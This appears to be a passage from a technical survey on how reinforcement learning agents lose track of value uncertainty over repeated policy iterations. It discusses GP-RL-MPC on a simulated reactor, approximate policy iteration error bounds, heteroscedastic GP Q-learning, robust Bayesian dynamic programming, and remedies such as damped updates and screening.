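In the world-model agent of *Mind Dreamer* (2026), the squared discount limits how strongly distant, uncertain states attract it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared factor is about 0.98, so the effective horizon for uncertainty is 50 steps instead of 100. The derivation assumes an independent shock at every step. If each shock has standard deviation $\sigma$, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about $7\sigma$, compared with $100\sigma$ if the same model error recurred at every step.

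*EUBRL* (2025) measures uncertainty about a transition by adding the posterior variances of the outcome probabilities. For Beta(2,2), success and failure contribute 0.05 each. The paper proves that the measure shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the number of observations. Unlike the local terms of Luis et al. and Zhou et al., the measure doesn't depend on the values of the outcomes, so uncertainty about whether a door will open still counts even if the reward is the same either way.

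*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) keeps one critic for each hypothesis about the dynamics, as QU-SAC does. The policy minimises a quantity that combines immediate cost with the predicted change in value, averaged over the critics. This objective accounts for how model uncertainty affects the expected cost, but if two actions have the same average, it does not favour the one on which the critics agree.

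## What happens to uncertainty over repeated policy iterations

The recursions in the previous section describe uncertainty about the value of a fixed policy. But a learning agent replaces its policy every round, and each new value estimate depends partly on the last one. Most algorithms carry only the mean to the next round, so the stated uncertainty can shrink every round while much of the error remains.

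### One round, step by step

Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, use the posterior variance of a learned value function to control a simulated chemical reactor. Their algorithm, GP-RL-MPC, still loses uncertainty at several points in a round, which makes it a useful example. An MPC controller plans three steps ahead, and a GP value model estimates the cost of everything after that. One round goes as follows:

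1. The GP learns the value of the current policy from the total discounted costs recorded under it.
2. The planner minimises three steps of predicted cost plus the GP's estimate of later costs. This defines a new policy.
3. The new policy controls the reactor in five rollouts of 1,000 steps.
4. The algorithm builds new targets from these rollouts and refits the GP, including its hyperparameters.

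The evaluation already loses some uncertainty, because the GP treats the recorded totals as independent, and totals from the same rollout are not, as the previous section explained. Li and Lee have 3,855 totals after discarding the end of each rollout. If the costs of different steps were independent, then with their discount factor of 0.98 these totals would determine the average total about as well as 39 independent ones. A GP that treats them all as independent would give a sigma for that average about ten times too small. Li and Lee hold back a fifth of the totals for diagnostics, but these are unlikely to reveal the problem because nearly all of them have a neighbour one step away in the training set.

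Policy improvement then picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose cost the GP underestimates (see the earlier section on planning with the mean). GP-RL-MPC doesn't put this minimum into its targets, but Q-learning methods do, so they pass the error on to the next estimate. With a correct posterior, the target can instead be too high for an agent that will find out which action is better. If two actions each have a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with independent errors, the target is 0, but the better action's expected cost is −0.56. The two means alone don't show how large either error could be.

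The new policy takes the reactor to states that the old one rarely or never visited. The old GP has a large sigma in those states, as it should, but the refit can remove it. From the second round onwards, the target at each visited state $x_i$ is

$$y_i = (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{old}}(x_i) + \tau\,G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the newly recorded total and $\tau$ is 0.1. The old posterior mean therefore makes up 90% of every target, even in states where it was little more than a guess. The new GP treats the target as an ordinary noisy measurement.

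Suppose the old GP's prediction for the value of a state has a mean of 50 and a sigma of 10, and 25 independent totals recorded there have a standard deviation of 20. The targets have a standard deviation of only 2, so the refitted GP has a sigma of about $2/\sqrt{25} = 0.4$. But every target contains 90% of the old mean's error, so the new estimate is typically off by about 9. The recorded totals alone would give a typical error of 4.

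Refitting the hyperparameters can make the overconfidence worse. Targets that come mostly from a smooth function look smoother and less noisy than the recorded costs. Maximum likelihood then tends to give a lower noise variance, and perhaps a longer lengthscale, both of which reduce sigma.

The influence of the baseline controller's costs also fades slowly. The first GP learned directly from these costs, and each later round reduces their weight by 10%. Li and Lee's final controllers came after five to eight rounds. If each GP roughly reproduced its targets, the baseline's costs still made up about 48% to 66% of the final value estimates. The final GP therefore describes a blend of several policies, and its sigma doesn't include the difference between that blend and the current policy.

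### How much an evaluation error can cost

A classical bound limits the damage from errors like these. Suppose that in every round, the estimated value of the current policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value in every state. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, restate the result for approximate policy iteration:

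$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \max_s\left[V^*(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s)\right] \le \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value, measured in reward, and $\pi_k$ is the policy in round $k$. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears twice because the damage builds up both over time and over rounds. If one next state looks $\varepsilon$ too good and another $\varepsilon$ too bad, the agent can choose an action that is worse by $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Repeating that choice at every step costs up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The next round can add as much again, while the existing loss shrinks only by a factor of $\gamma$:

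$$L_{k+1} \le \gamma L_k + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L_k$ is the largest loss in round $k$. An evaluation error of 1 allows an eventual loss of 180 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 19,800 at 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 in the first case or 100 in the second. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the error is below about 0.056 or 0.005.

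Scherrer and Lesner also give an example that reaches the bound. An agent moves along a row of numbered states. There is no penalty for staying in state 1 or for moving one state towards it, so the best policy never incurs a penalty. Staying in any other state carries a penalty that rises with the state's number. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the penalty for staying in state 2 is 1.8 per step.

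In the first round, the estimate for state 1 is 1 too low and the estimate for state 2 is 1 too high, so staying in state 2 looks as good as leaving. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it remains there forever and loses 18. In the next round the errors move one state along, and the agent leaves state 2 but gets stuck in state 3, where it loses 34.2. By the tenth round the loss is 117, and it approaches 180 with further rounds.

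This is a worst case because the errors must be as large as allowed, have opposite signs in the two states the agent compares, and move just as the policy changes. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a refitted value model. But its errors won't be harmless random noise either, because policy improvement favors actions whose values are overestimated.

The bound also applies in the limit of many rounds. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) gives a version for $k$ rounds, which replaces the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ with $2(\gamma - \gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)^2$.

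With Li and Lee's discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 646 after eight rounds, compared with 4,900 in the limit. At eight rounds, the bound also includes 85 times the error of the starting values, because little of that error has faded.

Both versions of the bound need the largest error over all states. *Approximate dynamic programming with $(\min,+)$ linear function approximation for Markov decision processes* (2014) points out that ordinary least-squares fitting controls only an average error, so it can't supply this maximum. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) bounds the average loss by average errors instead. That bound contains a coefficient that grows when later policies visit states that were rare in the training data. An agent can't calculate this coefficient without knowing the dynamics.

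Errors spread much less in some smoother problems. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) shows that the final value error is proportional to the evaluation error, provided the evaluation error is small enough. *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) studies the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. In its analysis, each round retains only a fixed fraction of the previous policy error and adds some new error. If that fraction is 0.5, the total error settles at no more than twice the error that one round adds.

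*Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton--Jacobi equations* (2026) similarly proves that the influence of earlier rounds fades geometrically. However, its bound multiplies the squared errors by a constant that grows exponentially with the time horizon and is at least 47 for a horizon of 1, so the bound still allows large errors.

Scherrer and Lesner propose changing the policy instead. Their agent cycles through all its policies so far, from newest to oldest, taking one action from each. If the agent also evaluates this combined policy in each round, the limit falls to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\varepsilon$ instead of $19{,}800\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. However, the agent keeps using its earliest policies, which few engineers would want on a machine where those policies were dangerous. Its performance can also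 fall between rounds, even with perfect evaluation.

### Adding sigma to the value estimate

GP-RL-MPC uses the uncertainty within each round by adding it to the terminal cost, the planner's estimate of all costs after its three-step horizon:

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

A positive $\kappa$ biases the planner toward plans that end where the value model has data. The GP estimates value after an action's known effect and before the next random disturbance. Its targets come from rollouts with disturbances, so its mean already averages over them and the planner doesn't have to do so online. Sigma then represents only uncertainty about the value model.

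The reactor turns a raw material into a product, which can react further into waste. The controller adjusts the flow through the reactor to keep the product's concentration at a target that changes every hour, while the concentration of the feed drifts at random. With $\kappa = 3$, the final controllers reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 80.5% over five random seeds (range 77% to 86%), compared with an MPC controller that had no terminal cost.

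This shows that the learned terminal cost is useful, but not that sigma is. Li and Lee therefore also ran $\kappa = 0$, which uses the mean alone, and $\kappa = -3$, which favours uncertain states. They measured the error at the end of each run's first unbroken series of improvements and divided it by the baseline's error:

| Risk coefficient κ | Remaining error, mean ± standard deviation | Rejects worse policies? |
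|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 ± 0.03 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.54 ± 0.37 | No |
| −3 | 0.71 ± 0.28 | No |

Only the runs with $\kappa = 3$ used screening, which rejects a new policy if its tracking error is higher than the best so far. Screening guarantees that the accepted policies never get worse, so we can learn little about sigma from the steady improvement at $\kappa = 3$. The measure in the table makes the comparison fairer because it stops every run at its first setback, much as screening would, but it ignores later recoveries. In one seed, the mean-only run reached an error of 0.39 in round six after several setbacks, below the 0.47 for $\kappa = 3$. A mean-only run that kept its best policy and continued searching might have done just as well.

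The evidence for $\kappa = 3$ over $\kappa = 0$ is suggestive at best. The gap of 0.35 is about twice its standard error, and no run used $\kappa = 3$ without screening or $\kappa = 0$ with it. Li and Lee also calculated the final scores from the same rollouts they used to choose between policies, with the same disturbances in every round. A test with fresh disturbances would show whether some of the improvement is specific to those five rollouts. A reduction of 80% would probably remain, but the ranking of policies with similar scores could change.

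Li and Lee acknowledge that sigma doesn't measure the difference between a simulator and a real plant. In their experiment, the "plant" is a simulation with the same equations as the planner's model, apart from the random disturbances. If the real reaction were slower than the simulated one, more simulated rollouts would reduce sigma without correcting the error.

### Errors that nearby targets share

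Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, isolate the difficulty of learning from earlier value estimates. Their method, HGPQ, has no dynamics model at all. It is meant for automated laboratories, where every episode is an expensive experiment. The method keeps one GP for each time step $t$, which estimates the total future reward $Q_t(x,u)$ of taking action $u$ in state $x$. After each episode, it refits these GPs backwards from the last step, with targets

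$$y = r + \max_u \mu_{t+1}(x', u)$$

where $r$ is the observed reward and $x'$ the observed next state. Each target can be wrong because the reward was noisy, because chance led to an unusual next state, or because $\mu_{t+1}$ was wrong. Noise in the reward and the next state is independent between transitions, so it averages out. The error in $\mu_{t+1}$ doesn't, because all transitions that lead to similar next states use nearly the same wrong value.

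Suppose 100 nearby targets have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in $\mu_{t+1}$ adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average is typically off by 0.51. A GP that ignores the shared error gives a sigma of 0.10. Adding the shared variance to the noise of every target, as some earlier methods do, only raises this to 0.11, because the GP still treats the errors as independent and averages them away.

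HGPQ therefore estimates only the independent part of the noise. It predicts each target from all the others and takes the difference. An error shared by neighbouring targets also appears in the prediction, so it largely cancels. A second GP models how the size of these differences varies between states and actions, and HGPQ gives more weight to targets where the differences are small. The shared error remains in the estimate as a bias, which disappears only as $\mu_{t+1}$ becomes accurate.

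This works well for learning speed. Bloor and colleagues compared HGPQ with eleven other methods on five simulated tasks, including a chemical reactor and a bioprocess, with 30 seeds each. They counted how many of 15 performance thresholds each run reached. HGPQ reached 69% within 150 episodes and 77% within 300. Only Ensemble-DQN, a deep learning method that uses several networks, matched the 77%, and it needed 2,000 episodes. HGPQ was fastest on the pendulum and a target-tracking task, but several older methods did about as well on a linear problem. On the reactor, three methods passed it after 2,000 episodes.

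Adding the variance of the next GP to each target's noise made little difference to final performance on most tasks, and slowed early learning on the pendulum and target tracking. However, it lowered the final cost on target tracking from 0.097 to 0.069. The shared error seems to matter less for finding a good policy than for estimating how good that policy is. HGPQ also explores by sampling from its posterior at each time step, and those samples do not reflect the uncertainty about later steps that the posterior omits.

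Bloor and colleagues prove that HGPQ's value error shrinks uniformly over the explored region under certain conditions. The proof assumes a fixed kernel and noise variances set when each target is collected, whereas the algorithm refits both after every episode. The proof also requires the agent to keep visiting every part of the region, which the algorithm encourages with random actions. Random actions are reasonable in an experiment where a bad result wastes one batch, but not near a limit that the agent must never cross.

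### Ways to keep more of the uncertainty

Several remedies keep more of the uncertainty or reduce the harm from losing it:

| Remedy | Extra cost | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy iteration in each sampled model | One full run per model | Which policy to use when the models disagree |
| Joint covariance across value estimates | Covariances between the errors of all targets | How to tell shared error from the true value function |
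| Robust Bayesian dynamic programming | Many sampled models for every update | How much caution is right over a whole rollout |
| Damped updates | Slower learning | How wrong the old estimate was |
| Screening on the real system | Real trials of every candidate | Whether a candidate is safe to try |

Running policy iteration separately in each sampled dynamics model is the cleanest approach in principle. All the values in a run come from the same model, so any model error stays the same at every step and in every round. The spread between runs measures uncertainty about the best achievable value, but not the value of any single policy. Suppose half the sampled models give a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and the other half do the opposite. Every run finds a policy worth 1, but an agent that has to choose without knowing which model is right can expect only 0.5.

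The agent could evaluate one shared policy in every model and improve it using the average value across models, much as QU-SAC does with its separate critics. The spread of values across models is then correct for that policy, apart from sampling error. But the usual guarantee of improvement no longer holds, because a simple average ignores that some models are more likely than others to lead to a given state.

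A joint covariance would let the GP account for errors shared between targets. Bloor and colleagues tested this with a single noise level for all targets at each time step. After 150 episodes, the final return was 105% below HGPQ's on the reactor and 74% below on the bioprocess. Without the joint covariance, the same kind of noise model gave returns only 25% and 12% below HGPQ's. A smooth shared error looks just like a smooth feature of the value function, so the GP can treat real structure in the targets as error. Bloor and colleagues didn't combine the joint covariance with HGPQ's varying noise levels, which might work better.

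*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) includes model uncertainty in every update of the value function. For each state and action, the algorithm draws models from the posterior, calculates the cost under each, and combines the results with a risk measure, such as the average over the worst 60% of models. If it instead takes the ordinary average over both models and outcomes, the update depends only on the mean transition probabilities, and the posterior variance again has no effect.

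Applying caution at every update can also make the algorithm too cautious overall. Suppose a robot must pass through ten doors, and its chance of getting through each door is either 90% or 98%, with equal probability. An algorithm that averages over the worst half of the models at every update assumes 90% each time, which gives a 35% chance of getting through all ten. If the doors are independent, averaging once over the worst half of the complete models gives 48%. The 35% figure is right only if all the doors share the same unknown chance.

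Han and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a near-optimal value as data accumulate, provided that the agent never stops exploring. In simulated betting and inventory problems, averaging over the worst models gave lower costs than the ordinary average when the environment changed after training. On real market data, the result was the opposite. The task was to hedge one stock-index option in each of two markets for about a year:

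| Method | Loss, CSI 300 option | Loss, SSE 50 option |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hedging formula | 455 | 253 |
| Cautious about the model | 401 | 190 |
| Ordinary average over models | 96 | 99 |

Two price histories are too few to show that caution is a mistake in general, but they don't support caution either. The method also requires finite sets of states and actions. For a pendulum on a grid of 10,000 states, with 10 actions and 100 sampled models, the stated complexity implies roughly a trillion operations per pass over the states.

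Damped updates, such as Li and Lee's soft targets, address a different problem. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how approximate policy iteration can cycle between policies, with no guarantee that any of them is good. Suppose the agent chooses policy A when an estimate is below 0.5 and policy B when it is above, but evaluating A gives 0.7 and evaluating B gives 0.3. With full updates, the estimate jumps between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. With $\tau = 0.1$, the estimate settles close to 0.5 and looks stable, but the agent still switches between A and B, and damping hasn't determined which policy is better. Li and Lee used only $\tau = 0.1$, so their experiments don't show how much the damping helped.

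Screening tests each new policy directly, so it can catch errors that sigma misses, including differences between the simulator and the real plant. But a few trials can favor the worse policy. If the tracking error varies by 20% between rollouts and each policy gets five rollouts, a policy that is 5% worse will look better about 35% of the time. Li and Lee reduce this noise by repeating the same disturbances for every policy, which is possible only in a simulator. On a real reactor, the operator would need more trials, and each one would run an unproven policy on the equipment. A backup controller, like those in the earlier sections on constraints and shielding, could take over if a trial went wrong.
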